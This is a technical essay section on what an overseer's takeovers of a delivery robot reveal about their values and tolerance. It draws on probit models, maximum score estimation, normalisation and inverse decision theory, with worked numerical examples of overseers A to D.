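An overseer's tolerance is mostly a limit on what they will accept, whereas a just-noticeable difference is a limit on what a person can perceive. Overseer A can see that 0.9 m is less than 1.5 m but still allows the shorter distance. The same algebra applies to both, but its assumptions are harder to defend for takeovers.

The analyst has to know the reference action. Walls help by capping the clearance, but an overseer might not want the robot right against the wall. If A would steer at 0.9 m in the 1.0 m corridor, A's boundary there is 0.2 m. An analyst who assumes a reference action of 1.0 m will record a step of 0.8 m, compared with 0.7 m on the pavement, and wrongly conclude that clearance matters less to A at close range.

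The weakest assumption is that the tolerance is constant. Imagine an overseer who values clearance at d, just as A does, but becomes more nervous as space gets tighter. Their tolerance is 0.7 on the pavement, 0.37 in the 1.0 m corridor and 0.25 where the best clearance is 0.8 m. They take over below 0.8, 0.63 and 0.55 m, exactly like D. If their tolerance continues to fall in the same way, their takeovers meet all three of Scott and Suppes's conditions, because D's do. Checking the conditions can therefore reveal some varying tolerances but can never confirm a constant one. One would also expect a person to be readier to take over in a narrow passage, so the change that supplies the new reference action may well change the tolerance too.

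The same problem arises if the values themselves change with the surroundings. People may think a pass at 0.5 m is rude on an open pavement but normal in a corridor. If they do, boundaries from the two places don't belong on one scale.

Finally, the options have to be closely spaced. Ng, an economist who published a related result in 1975, objects to relying on consumer data because market records are usually too coarse to reveal such small differences, so experiments may be necessary. Takeover logs are better suited to this than market records, since clearance varies continuously and a robot passes many people. But the logs will have little data at small clearances. To find A's second step, the robot would have to pass people at around 10 cm, which few test teams would allow.

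### Comparing two overseers

Even if these assumptions hold, takeovers show each person's values only relative to their own tolerance, so setting everyone's tolerance to 1 doesn't make their values comparable. With that unit, a metre of clearance is worth 1/0.7 = 1.43 to A and 10/7 = 1.43 to B. But B would take over in the same situations whether they cared as much about pedestrians as A does, or cared ten times as much and were ten times as reluctant to take over. The ambiguity is harmless for a robot that serves only one of them, because the choice of unit doesn't affect any decision, but it matters for a robot that has to weigh A's wishes against B's.

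On the corresponding step for just-noticeable differences, Argenziano and Gilboa say that the existence of such differences makes comparisons between people meaningful but does not show that the comparisons should rest on them. The proposal that they should goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable".

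To support it, Argenziano and Gilboa add an axiom called Consistency, which says that if a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it exactly when that person does and be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. They prove that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with each person's weight proportional to 1/δ, at least across outcomes that are whole numbers of steps apart. In effect, each person's noticeable steps count equally.

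The rule has some moral appeal when the threshold reflects need. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres from the car park, so the rule gives them the nearest space. Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case where the rule seems unfair. The better of two wines goes to the connoisseur, who can detect many steps between them, perhaps only because they could afford to learn. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a model with several periods would also include the value of educating the other person's palate.

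The rule is harder to defend for overseers. Consistency applies when a change affects only one person, so, as Ng points out, it requires people who care only about their own consumption. But overseers judge how a robot treats other people, and two of them may have opinions about the same pass. Ng suggests holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their goods, but he accepts that choice data alone would then no longer be enough.

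The weights would also depend on how easily each overseer can take over, which shouldn't affect them. Someone who values clearance exactly as A does but has a handier remote control might have a tolerance of 0.35. Each metre of clearance would then be worth 2.86 tolerances to them, and the robot would give their wishes twice the weight of A's. An overseer could also gain influence by taking over sooner, which would exaggerate their sensitivity. Argenziano and Gilboa observe that people can't easily do this in their setting, since nobody can detect differences that they don't perceive.

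Economists face a similar difficulty when they compare the value of income to different people. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, finds that there is no objective way to compare wellbeing between people and that every existing approach needs strong assumptions. This suggests that the weights must be a matter of judgment.

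## What an inconsistent overseer reveals, and what must be assumed about the noise

Real overseers sometimes misjudge a distance, look away for a moment or change their minds, so they don't always make the same decision about the same action. Under the right assumptions, this inconsistency makes their takeovers more informative, because how often an overseer takes over then depends on the size of the value gap.

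### From value gaps to frequencies

To allow for inconsistency, we add a random error to the overseer's judgment. They now take over when

V(s,r) − V(s,a) + error > t.

Suppose the error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ in every situation. This σ is the *noise scale*. The chance of a takeover is then

P(takeover) = Φ((value gap − t)/σ),

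where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(2) is 98% and Φ(−1) is 16%. Statisticians call this a probit model, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula is a version of it. An overseer whose value gap exactly equals their tolerance takes over half the time, so the boundary is now the set of actions with a 50% chance of a takeover.

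Suppose overseer A has a noise scale σ of 0.2. At 0.6 m, A's value gap is 0.9, which is 0.2 above the tolerance of 0.7, so A takes over in Φ(1) = 84% of such passes. An analyst who has seen many passes can work backwards from the takeover frequencies. A frequency of 84% at 0.6 m means that the gap exceeds the tolerance by one σ, and 98% at 0.4 m means that the excess is two σ. A therefore loses as much value going from 0.8 m to 0.6 m as going from 0.6 m to 0.4 m. If A were consistent, the log would contain only takeovers at both 0.6 m and 0.4 m.

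Overseer D, who values a clearance of d at −1/d, has the same boundary as A. If D's noise scale is 0.417, the two also agree at 0.6 m, but not elsewhere:

| Clearance | A takes over in | D takes over in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 2% of passes | 16% of passes |
| 1.0 m | 16% | 27% |
| 0.8 m | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 m | 84% | 84% |
| 0.4 m | 98% | 99.9% |

The reference action is 1.5 m throughout, so A and D would be indistinguishable if both were consistent.

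Takeover frequencies still can't distinguish B or C from A. They depend only on (value gap − t)/σ, so a gap of 2 with t = 1 and σ = 1 gives Φ(1) = 84%, and so does a gap of 4 with t = 2 and σ = 2. B's values and tolerance are ten times A's, so if B's noise scale is also ten times A's, B takes over exactly as often as A at every clearance. C's higher reference value and higher tolerance still cancel. Noise can therefore help reveal a reshaping of the values, but not a change of units or an equal rise in the reference value and tolerance.

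### What a fitted model estimates

Analysts usually assume that the value of an action is a weighted sum of features they can measure, such as clearance and speed. Write this as V = w·x, where x lists the features and w their weights, and let x_r be the features of the reference action. The probit model becomes

P(takeover) = Φ((w·x_r − w·x − t)/σ) = Φ(α − β·x),

with β = w/σ and α = (w·x_r − t)/σ. Fitting the model to a log gives estimates of β and α only. For A, β is 1/0.2 = 5 per metre and α is (1.5 − 0.7)/0.2 = 4. For B, they are 10/2 = 5 and (15 − 7)/2 = 4, and for C, 1/0.2 = 5 and (2.0 − 1.2)/0.2 = 4. The single intercept α merges the value of the reference action with the tolerance, which is why C looks like A.

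The ratio of two weights doesn't depend on the noise scale σ. Suppose an overseer values a pass at clearance d and speed v at d − 0.5v. With σ = 0.2, the weights come out as 5 and −2.5, so each extra metre per second is as bad as losing half a metre of clearance.

To split the intercept, the analyst has to know the reference action in at least one place. Suppose the walls of a corridor hold A and C to a reference action of 1.0 m. A's intercept there is (1.0 − 0.7)/0.2 = 1.5. The intercept is also 5 × 1.0 − t/σ, so t/σ must be 3.5, which makes A's tolerance equivalent to 3.5/5 = 0.7 m of clearance. On the pavement, 4 = 5r − 3.5, so A would steer at 1.5 m. The same steps give C a tolerance equivalent to 1.2 m and a preferred clearance of 2.0 m. Both calculations require the tolerance, the noise scale and the weight on clearance to be the same in the corridor and on the pavement.

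Variation in A's reference action alone isn't enough to determine t/σ. If the analyst knew only that the corridor lowers the reference action by 0.5 m, the intercept's fall from 4 to 1.5 would just confirm that the weight is 5 per metre. If they knew that A steers at 1.5 m on the pavement, they could calculate t/σ = 5 × 1.5 − 4 = 3.5 without using the corridor.

That shortcut relies heavily on the values being linear up to the reference action. The second overseer from the start sees no benefit in clearance beyond 1 m and has a tolerance of 0.2. Given the same noise, their weight and intercept in a log of passes below 1 m would match A's, so the analyst would wrongly infer a tolerance of 0.7. Wider passes would reveal the mistake, because this overseer takes over in 16% of them whatever the clearance, whereas A's rate falls to 2% by 1.2 m.

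### How much the shape of the error contributes

A and D have different frequencies in the table because both overseers' errors follow a bell curve. If D's errors were lopsided, D could match A everywhere. D would have to overstate the gap by more than 0.417 in one pass in 44, and understate it by more than 1.25 just as often. An analyst who allows any shape of error and any shape of value can't tell the two overseers apart, and again knows only the boundary.

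Most analysts assume the values are linear and then ask how little they need to assume about the error. The economist Charles Manski answered this question in 1988 for threshold-crossing models, in which a yes-or-no outcome depends on whether a linear score plus an error passes a threshold. For takeovers, the score is the value gap minus the tolerance.

| Assumption about the error | What unlimited takeovers identify | Variation needed in the features |
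|---|---|---|
| Its mean is zero in every situation | Nothing | No amount is enough |
| Its median is zero in every situation | Weights and intercept, up to a common positive factor | Rich |
| Its distribution depends on the features only through the score | Feature weights, up to a common factor that may be negative | Rich |
| It has the same unknown distribution in every situation | Everything in the two rows above | Rich |
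| It has the same known distribution in every situation | Weights and intercept exactly | No feature is a fixed combination of the others |

For the last row, the analyst must know σ as well as the shape of the error distribution. If they know only that the error is normal, they get the weights and intercept divided by σ.

Assuming that the errors have a mean of zero does nothing to narrow down A's weights. A takes over in 69% of passes at 0.7 m. Suppose such a pass is actually well within A's tolerance, with a gap 1 smaller than t. Errors of +2 in 69% of passes and −4.45 in the other 31% would average zero and produce exactly the frequency in the log. One can invent errors like these separately for each clearance, so every set of weights fits.

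A median of zero rules out this trick. The error is then positive half the time, so an overseer who takes over in more than half of passes must have a gap above their tolerance. However, a frequency of 98% then gives no more information than one of 69%, since both are above one half. The analyst therefore has the same information that a consistent overseer would have given, and uses linearity to calculate the trade-off from it. If the 50% point is 0.8 m at 1 m/s and 1.3 m at 2 m/s, each extra metre per second is worth 0.5 m.

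The usual method under this assumption is Manski's maximum score estimator, which picks the weights that correctly classify the most decisions. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the error may depend on the features in any way, as long as its median stays at zero. The method also needs a lot of data. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) describes its rate of convergence as cube-root, so an estimate ten times as precise takes about 1,000 times as many passes, compared with 100 times for a probit model.

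*Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors* (Komarova, 2009) gives the conditions for rich variation that Manski proved sufficient in 1985. No feature may be a fixed combination of the others, and at least one feature with a non-zero weight must vary continuously over the whole number line, whatever values the others take. Clearance can't be negative, so it doesn't strictly meet the second condition. But that condition is meant to ensure that two different sets of weights disagree about some action that actually occurs, and continuous variation in clearance around the boundary at every speed is enough for that.

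Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, prove that a probit or logistic model with the wrong error distribution can still recover the feature weights up to a positive factor. Besides Manski's conditions, their result assumes that the error depends on the features only through the score, and that the average of each feature at a given score is a linear function of that score. Jointly normal features meet the second requirement, but the passes of a trained robot probably don't, since it will have learned to avoid one side of the boundary. Even when the theorem applies, the intercept can be off by an unknown amount, so an analyst may correctly estimate how the overseer trades speed against clearance but still misjudge the overseer's tolerance.

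### Bounds when features take few values

Suppose the robot passes people only at a distance d of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m and a speed v of 1 or 2 m/s. Its overseer values a pass at d − 0.5v, as before. Under the median assumption, the analyst measures everything in metres of clearance and estimates two numbers, the extra clearance k needed to offset each metre per second of speed and the threshold m. The overseer takes over more than half the time when d − kv < m, or equivalently when d < m + kv.

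At 1 m/s the overseer usually takes over at 0.5 m but not at 1.0 m, so 0.5 < m + k ≤ 1.0. At 2 m/s they usually take over at 1.0 m but not at 1.5 m, so 1.0 < m + 2k ≤ 1.5. Subtracting the first condition from the second leaves 0 < k < 1. Each extra metre per second raises the clearance the overseer requires by somewhere between 0 and 1 m, and more passes at the same speeds and clearances won't narrow that range. If the clearances were 10 cm apart, at 0.75 m, 0.85 m and so on, the same subtraction would put k between 0.4 and 0.6.

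Komarova does this for any number of features by eliminating one unknown at a time until only one remains, which gives the tightest possible interval for each weight. Sometimes no weights satisfy all the conditions, as happened with her data on whether married women had jobs. Either sampling error or a wrong model could have caused this.

Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, study the smallest case, with one feature that takes two values. Suppose the robot passes either slowly or fast, and a fast pass is worth one unit less than a slow one. The unknown is the gap of a slow pass minus the tolerance. If the overseer usually takes over at both speeds, the unknown is above 0. If they usually take over only from fast passes, it is between −1 and 0, and if they usually let both go, it is below −1. Its exact value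 can be found only if the overseer takes over from exactly half of slow passes, which makes it 0, or exactly half of fast ones, which makes it −1.

Ties are therefore the most informative observations, but maximum score can't use them. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026) shows that the estimator jumps between regions when there is a tie. If the true rate for slow passes is 50%, the rate in a log might be 49% or 51%, and the estimate will be "between −1 and 0" in the first case and "above 0" in the second, however long the log is. The paper's remedy is to rerun the estimator on many smaller samples from the log and keep the values that appear in more than a chosen share of the results, where that share must be over half. This leaves only 0, the boundary between the two regions. An exact tie is unlikely for an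 overseer, but a near-tie causes the same problem in a log of moderate length.

Every real log has gaps, because the robot has passed a limited number of people. For this reason, *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* defines a "finite sample identified set", which contains all the weights that are consistent with what the model implies about the situations in the log.

A probit model would give a single value for each unknown, even with three clearances and two speeds. The assumed bell curve fills the gaps between the observed clearances, so the extra precision depends on how accurate that assumption is.

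### When the noise changes

Suppose A gets tired in the evening and the noise scale doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The estimated weight on clearance falls from 5 to 2.5 per metre, and the intercept falls from 4 to 2. The estimates would be the same if A stayed alert but cared half as much about pedestrians and had half the tolerance. An analyst who fits the two sessions separately, with σ = 1 in each, could conclude that A's concern for pedestrians fades during the day.

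Fitting the sessions together, with one noise scale and an allowance for the time of day, can be worse, because A can appear to change when A's values and tolerance haven't. At 1.0 m, A takes over in 16% of passes when alert and 31% when tired. If most of the logged passes are like these, A appears to become stricter in the evening, as if each pass were 10 cm closer. At 0.6 m, the rate falls from 84% when alert to 69% when tired, so a log of mostly close passes makes A appear more lenient by the same amount.

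The same thing can happen with features of the action. If fast passes are harder to judge, an overseer who doesn't care about speed will take over more often from fast passes at 1.0 m, and we would infer from the model that they dislike speed. Komarova ran a simulation in which the error had a median of zero but depended on the features. The maximum score estimates matched the range of weights that the data allowed. The probit and logistic estimates fell inside that range but far from the weights that had generated the data.

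Maximum score still works because extra noise doesn't move the 50% point, which is 0.8 m whether A is alert or tired. The test team can also solve the problem by setting one feature itself. *Partial Identification in Monotone Binary Models* (Magnac and Maurin, 2008) gives the example of surveys in which the experimenter picks a sum and asks people whether they would pay it for something. The error may then differ between kinds of people, as long as it doesn't depend on the sum. *Simple Estimators for Binary Choice Models With Endogenous Regressors* (Dong and Lewbel, 2012) offers estimators that use a feature of this kind and allow the spread of the error to vary in unknown ways.

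For a robot, the chosen feature could be clearance. On each occasion, A would take over if the clearance were below some threshold, which varies because of A's errors. Suppose the team tests clearances 40 cm apart and finds that A takes over in 98% of passes at 0.4 m, 50% at 0.8 m, 2% at 1.2 m and none at 1.6 m. The team can safely assume 100% at 0 m. A's threshold is then between 0.4 m and 0.8 m on 48% of occasions, between 0.8 m and 1.2 m on another 48%, and in one of the outer intervals on the remaining 4%. Putting every threshold at the bottom of its interval gives an average of 0.6 m, and putting every one at the top gives 1.0 m. These bounds hold whether or not the errors follow a bell curve, and whether A is tired or alert. Assuming that the errors have a mean of zero is no use by itself, but here it makes the average threshold equal to A's boundary, so the boundary must also lie between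 0.6 m and 1.0 m.

### What depends on setting σ to 1

Since takeovers don't reveal σ, software for probit models sets it to 1. This is a *normalisation*, a choice of unit for something the data can't determine. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a test for whether such a choice matters. The test groups together all the settings of the unknowns that are equivalent under the model. A prediction is safe if it is the same for every setting in a group. If it differs, the data can't in general determine it, and any single figure the software prints for it comes from the normalisation.

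For A, B and C, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 0.2, the test gives:

| Prediction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover at 0.7 m | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Fall in that chance if the robot keeps 0.8 m instead | 19 points | 19 points | 19 points |
| Value gained by keeping 0.8 m instead of 0.7 m | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance | 0.7 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Tolerance in metres of clearance | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 1.2 m |
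| Gap at 0.2 m ÷ gap at 0.7 m | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The first two rows are safe, as Gao finds for choice probabilities and marginal effects in general. Ratios of feature weights, such as the exchange rate between speed and clearance, are also safe. The value gained and the tolerance depend on the unit. In the last two rows, A and B agree, so setting σ to 1 is harmless. C differs, however, and the analyst needs to know a reference action before reporting either figure.

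The difference between A and C can change what the robot should do in a case like the parked van. If it must pass either two people at 0.9 m or one at 0.2 m, and value gaps again add up, A's totals are 1.2 for the two people and 1.3 for the one, so the robot should pass the two. C's totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so the robot should pass the one.

Percentage changes in value need care because they depend on where zero is set. Gao points out that a rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. The zero for an overseer's values is arbitrary too, since adding a constant to all of them leaves every takeover unchanged. Moving from 1.0 m to 1.5 m raises the value of a pass by 50% for A, but by only 25% if we first add 1 to all of A's values.

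Some analysts set the weight on clearance to 1 instead of setting σ to 1, which expresses everything in metres. This works badly for an overseer who hardly cares about clearance, because it means dividing by a number close to zero. Two overseers who care 100 and 200 times as much about speed as about clearance would seem very different, although both care almost only about speed.

Gao also distinguishes normalisations from assumptions that look like them. Choosing a bell curve over some other shape is an assumption, because it changes which frequencies the model can produce. Setting σ to 1 can become an assumption too. Economists modelling how children acquire skills have found that fixing the scale of skill separately in each period can bias the results if the rest of the model already links the periods. A similar problem can arise in a log with several sessions. If an analyst lets A's values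 differ between morning and evening, setting σ to 1 in each session is harmless, but the two sets of weights aren't comparable. If the analyst assumes that A's values stay the same all day, which is more plausible, the fall in the weight from 5 to 2.5 means that the noise doubled, so setting σ to 1 in both sessions would contradict the data.

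## Why actions far from the boundary reveal little

Suppose again that overseer A is perfectly consistent, and that the analyst knows A takes over below some fixed clearance. The delivery robot's log contains a takeover at 0.7 m and a pass at 0.9 m that A allowed. A pass at 1.3 m adds nothing, because A is certain to allow it, and a pass at 0.3 m adds nothing because A is certain to take over. Only a pass between 0.7 m and 0.9 m can narrow the range in which the boundary might lie, and as that range shrinks, fewer of the robot's passes fall inside it.

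### Searching for the boundary

A test team that chooses the clearances can use binary search, which halves the range of possible boundaries with each pass. Suppose the team knows only that the boundary is between 0 and 1.5 m. They send the robot past at the midpoint, 0.75 m, and A takes over, so the boundary is higher. They try 1.125 m next, and A does not take over, so they try 0.94 m, the middle of the remaining range. Eight passes cut the range from 1.5 m to 1.5/2⁸ m, or about 0.6 cm.

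Suppose the team only watches a robot whose clearances are scattered evenly between 0 and 1.5 m. After n passes, the gap between the closest tolerated pass and the closest refused one averages about 3/n metres, so it takes some 300 passes to reach 1 cm. Reaching 1 mm takes 3,000 passes, but only 11 with binary search. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule for a threshold without noise. Passive learning needs a number of labelled examples that grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error allowed, while binary search needs only about log(1/ε). According to *Activized Learning* (2011), binary search needs only log₂(m) + 1 labels to match whatever a method can learn from m labelled examples, so the team can learn as much from 11 well-chosen passes as from 1,024 random ones.

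Binary search isn't necessarily the best method if takeovers carry a higher penalty than quiet passes. *Auditing* (2013) studies problems in which the penalty for a question depends on the answer, and shows that the total penalty for finding a noiseless threshold can then be constant, while with binary search it can be as high as log₂(m). The team could start the robot at 1.5 m and bring it 1 cm closer each time. That takes about 70 quiet passes but only one takeover, and the robot never gets closer to anyone than 0.79 m.

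### Inverse decision theory

Most overseers watch whatever the machine happens to do. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) calculates how many decisions an analyst has to observe in that situation. In its setting, called inverse decision theory, a person makes a series of separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and the analyst infers from them how the person weighs the two possible mistakes.

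Laidlaw and Russell's main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, given the records and test results. The doctor can err by treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack or by failing to treat one who is. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the costs affect the doctor's decisions only through the cost parameter c, which is the extra cost of treating wrongly divided by the sum of the extra costs of the two mistakes. If needless treatment has an extra cost of 1 and a missed heart attack has an extra cost of 9, then c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Everything else about the costs is a choice of unit or an added constant, which doesn't change any decision.

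With the costs rescaled to c and 1 − c, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q), because it is a mistake with probability 1 − q. Not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c. An optimal doctor therefore treats everyone whose probability is at least the threshold c, here 10%.

To estimate c, the analyst works out q for each patient and picks any threshold that fits all the decisions. The estimate is within ε of the truth if the record contains at least one patient whose q is less than ε above c and one whose q is less than ε below it. Suppose each of these two strips contains a patient with probability at least p_c × ε, so that p_c measures how densely cases fall around the threshold. The chance that m patients all miss a given strip is then at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than e^(−m p_c ε). Keeping the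 total chance of failure below δ requires that this be no more than δ/2 for each strip, which gives

m ≥ log(2/δ)/(p_c ε),

where log is the natural logarithm.

For an error of at most ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence, δ is also 0.05 and log(2/δ) is 3.69. If p_c = 1, as it would be if every probability were equally common, the analyst needs 3.69/0.05 = 74 decisions. If p_c = 0.1, they need 738. In both cases the bound allows for an average of just over seven patients within 0.05 of the threshold. The remaining 67 or 731 decisions contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

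No algorithm can avoid this. Laidlaw and Russell imagine two doctors with thresholds of ½ − ε and ½ + ε, who see few patients between those thresholds and many whose condition is obvious. The doctors' records are identical until they see a patient they disagree on. With fewer than log(1/(2δ))/(8p_c ε) decisions, any algorithm will, for one of the two doctors, have a probability greater than δ of misestimating the threshold by at least ε. For the numbers above, that minimum is about 6 decisions when p_c = 1 and 58 when p_c = 0.1. These are about a thirteenth of 74 and 738, but they depend on p_c and ε in the same way.

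If every case is clear-cut, so that q is always 0 or 1, the two doctors never disagree. Any algorithm is then wrong by at least ε for one of them at least half the time, however long the record. Everyone releases a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, whether they care more about public health or about freedom of movement. Their decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test reveals more about their priorities. In this setting, the analyst needs uncertainty to infer preferences, although researchers had expected it to make the task harder.

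Predicting decisions is easier than inferring the values behind them. If hardly any patients have a heart attack risk between 5% and 40%, any treatment threshold in that range predicts nearly every decision. But a 5% threshold implies that a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad.

### Why probability gives a scale

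The analyst can infer a ratio of costs from the doctor's threshold because expected cost is, by assumption, proportional to probability, so a 20% chance of a heart attack is exactly twice as bad as a 10% chance. A's boundary at 0.8 m gives no such ratio of values, because nobody knows in advance how value depends on clearance. That is why D's curve fits the takeovers as well as A's straight line.

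The same approach works when the danger is a matter of chance. Suppose the robot is nearing a blind corner, and there is a probability q that someone is about to step out. A collision would do harm H, and the tolerance t consists entirely of the effort of taking over. The expected harm of carrying on is qH, so the overseer takes over when qH > t, or q > t/H. A threshold of 10% means that they consider a collision ten times as bad as the effort of taking over. The analyst learns this without varying the reference action, and a test team could also stage such gambles to find the threshold. However, this still measures the harm only in units of tolerance.

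Laidlaw and Russell also suggest estimating c separately for different groups, for example to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to patients with and without insurance. An analyst could likewise compare adults and children at the blind corner, but a lower threshold for children might again reflect only a lower tolerance.

The analyst also has to know q, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rare in practice. They also assume that people minimise expected cost, which people often don't. If an overseer reacts to a 5% risk as though it were 10%, they will take over at 5% instead of 10%, and the analyst will conclude that they consider a collision twenty times as bad as taking over, rather than ten times.

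### Decision makers who make systematic mistakes

A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell show that this does no harm if the analyst knows which information the doctor uses. The analyst replaces q with the probability given that information alone. The same bound on m then applies, with p_c now describing how the new probabilities are spread around c. The result extends to other restricted sets of rules, as long as raising c switches decisions in only one direction.

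If the analyst doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring, the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. Laidlaw and Russell prove that some problems require this many. The number also rises with the variety of rules the doctor might be using, but if the doctor relies on a few features out of many, it grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

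Even unlimited data can fail to reveal c in this case. Laidlaw and Russell construct an example with two pieces of evidence that always point the same way. Someone who looks only at one and has c = 0.4 makes the same decisions as someone who looks only at the other and has c = 0.6. Their positive result therefore needs an extra smoothness condition that rules out such coincidences.

Even if we assume that the doctor is nearly optimal, we can't reliably infer c from their decisions. A doctor with c = 0.55 who mistakenly uses a threshold of 0.45 makes the same decisions as an optimal doctor with c = 0.45. If few patients fall between the two values, the doctor loses very little by this mistake, and few decisions show which threshold they use.

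### How much one noisy takeover tells

When an overseer is consistent, a distant decision adds no information once the analyst has one closer to the boundary on the same side. Distant decisions still add some information if the overseer is inconsistent, and statisticians measure the amount with *Fisher information*. This quantity adds up over independent observations, and the standard error of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

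Take the probit model, in which the chance of a takeover is Φ(z), where z is the value gap minus the tolerance, divided by the noise scale σ. Suppose the boundary moves by a small fraction h of a noise unit. The chance of a takeover changes by φ(z)h, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The analyst has to detect this change through the randomness of a yes-or-no outcome, whose variance is Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)). The information is the square of the change per unit of h, divided by the variance:

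I(z) = φ(z)²/[Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))].

Yang and Stufken (2009), in *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters*, give this formula for the probit model, along with a second one, z²I(z), for the steepness of the response. Steepness here means how quickly takeovers become more frequent as the action gets worse. For A, whose noise scale is 0.2, one noise unit is 20 cm of clearance, and the formulas give:

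| Noise units from the boundary | A's clearance | Information about location | Passes needed to locate the boundary to within 2 cm | Information about steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 m | 0.64 | 157 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 or 1.0 m | 0.44 | 228 | 0.44 |
| 1.6 | 0.48 or 1.12 m | 0.24 | 421 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.4 or 1.2 m | 0.13 | 763 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.2 or 1.4 m | 0.015 | about 6,900 | 0.13 |

The fourth column assumes a standard error of 2 cm and an analyst who already knows the steepness. Three noise units from the boundary, the analyst needs about 44 times as many passes as at the boundary. If A's boundary were at 0.78 m instead of 0.80 m, the share of takeovers at 0.8 m would fall from 50% to 46%. At 1.4 m it would fall from one pass in 741 to one in 1,033, a change that takes thousands of passes to detect. With logistic errors of the same standard deviation, the analyst would need about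 58 times as many passes, so the steep decline isn't specific to the bell curve.

Passes exactly at the boundary contain no information about steepness, because A takes over from half of them whatever the noise scale. The information peaks about 1.6 noise units away, where A takes over from 95% or 5% of passes. Farther out, it falls again because nearly every outcome is the same.

Estimating both the boundary and the noise σ requires takeover rates from at least two clearances. A rate of 84% at 0.6 m fits a boundary at 0.8 m with σ = 0.2, but also a boundary at 0.7 m with σ = 0.1. *Approximate cost-efficient sequential designs for binary response models* (Karvanen, 2008) lists the best pair of test points under a common criterion that combines the errors in both estimates. For the probit model, they are 1.138σ on either side of the boundary. For A, these points are 0.57 m and 1.03 m, where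 the chances of a takeover are 87.2% and 12.8%.

Karvanen's application was a physics experiment on superconducting circuits, where ethics did not limit his choice of test points. Testing a robot among pedestrians is more like the toxicity studies that Yang and Stufken mention, in which high doses are forbidden. Yang and Stufken prove that if all the permitted test points lie on one side of the boundary, the best design needs only two of them, and one can be the permitted point closest to the boundary. So if the test team forbids passes closer than 1.0 m, it should make some at exactly 1.0 m.

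Choosing good test points requires a rough idea of where the boundary is. Plain binary search is a risky way to estimate this when the overseer is inconsistent. At 0.75 m, A fails to take over in 40% of passes, and after any such pass the search would discard the half of the range that contains the boundary. Psychologists who measure the faintest sound a person can hear usually update their estimate after every answer instead. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, which describes software for such tests, explains a procedure that always presents the next sound at the "sweetpoint", the level where the estimate of the threshold varies least.

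Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* that researchers often assume a value for steepness, because estimating it along with the threshold takes many more trials, and that a wrong assumption can bias the threshold. For takeovers, steepness also matters in its own right because it measures how quickly value falls relative to the noise.

Distant passes are also a poor guide to how bad distant actions are, information the robot needs when the parked van blocks its way. At 0.2 m, D's value gap is more than three times A's. But with the noise scales from before, D almost never allows such a pass, and A allows only one in 741. In a log of 100 passes at 0.2 m, D would take over every time, and there is an 87% chance that A would too.

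### What happens as the machine improves

During training, the robot's own behaviour determines where the observations fall. Early on, it crosses the boundary by mistake in both directions. If it learns to avoid takeovers, it moves away from the boundary, and each new pass provides less information. A thousand passes at 0.8 m would locate A's boundary to within about 0.8 cm, while a thousand at 1.4 m would locate it to within about 5 cm at best, and that estimate would rest on one or two takeovers. In Laidlaw and Russell's terms, p_c falls towards zero as the robot improves.

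A robot in this position can't easily tell whether the overseer has changed. Suppose A becomes more lenient and the boundary moves from 0.8 m to 0.6 m. At 1.4 m, the expected number of takeovers per thousand passes falls from 1.35 to 0.03. But even with the old boundary, there was a 26% chance of seeing none, so a thousand passes without a takeover are weak evidence of a change.

Many policies may avoid takeovers, so the robot needs another way to choose among them. Pronovost and colleagues propose Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, which combines the takeovers with a policy the robot already has and uses that policy to make the choice. In their experiments, it consistently improved performance, especially when interventions were sparse or weakly informative. The method depends on the earlier policy being a reasonable guide to what the overseer wants.

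Takeovers prevent data from being collected on the other side of the boundary. Suppose the robot drifts towards a pedestrian, and A is consistent and checks the clearance every 10 cm. A allows 0.8 m and takes over at 0.7 m. This brackets the boundary closely, much like the team's gradual approach from 1.5 m, but the log has no data on what would have happened at 0.5 m or 0.3 m.

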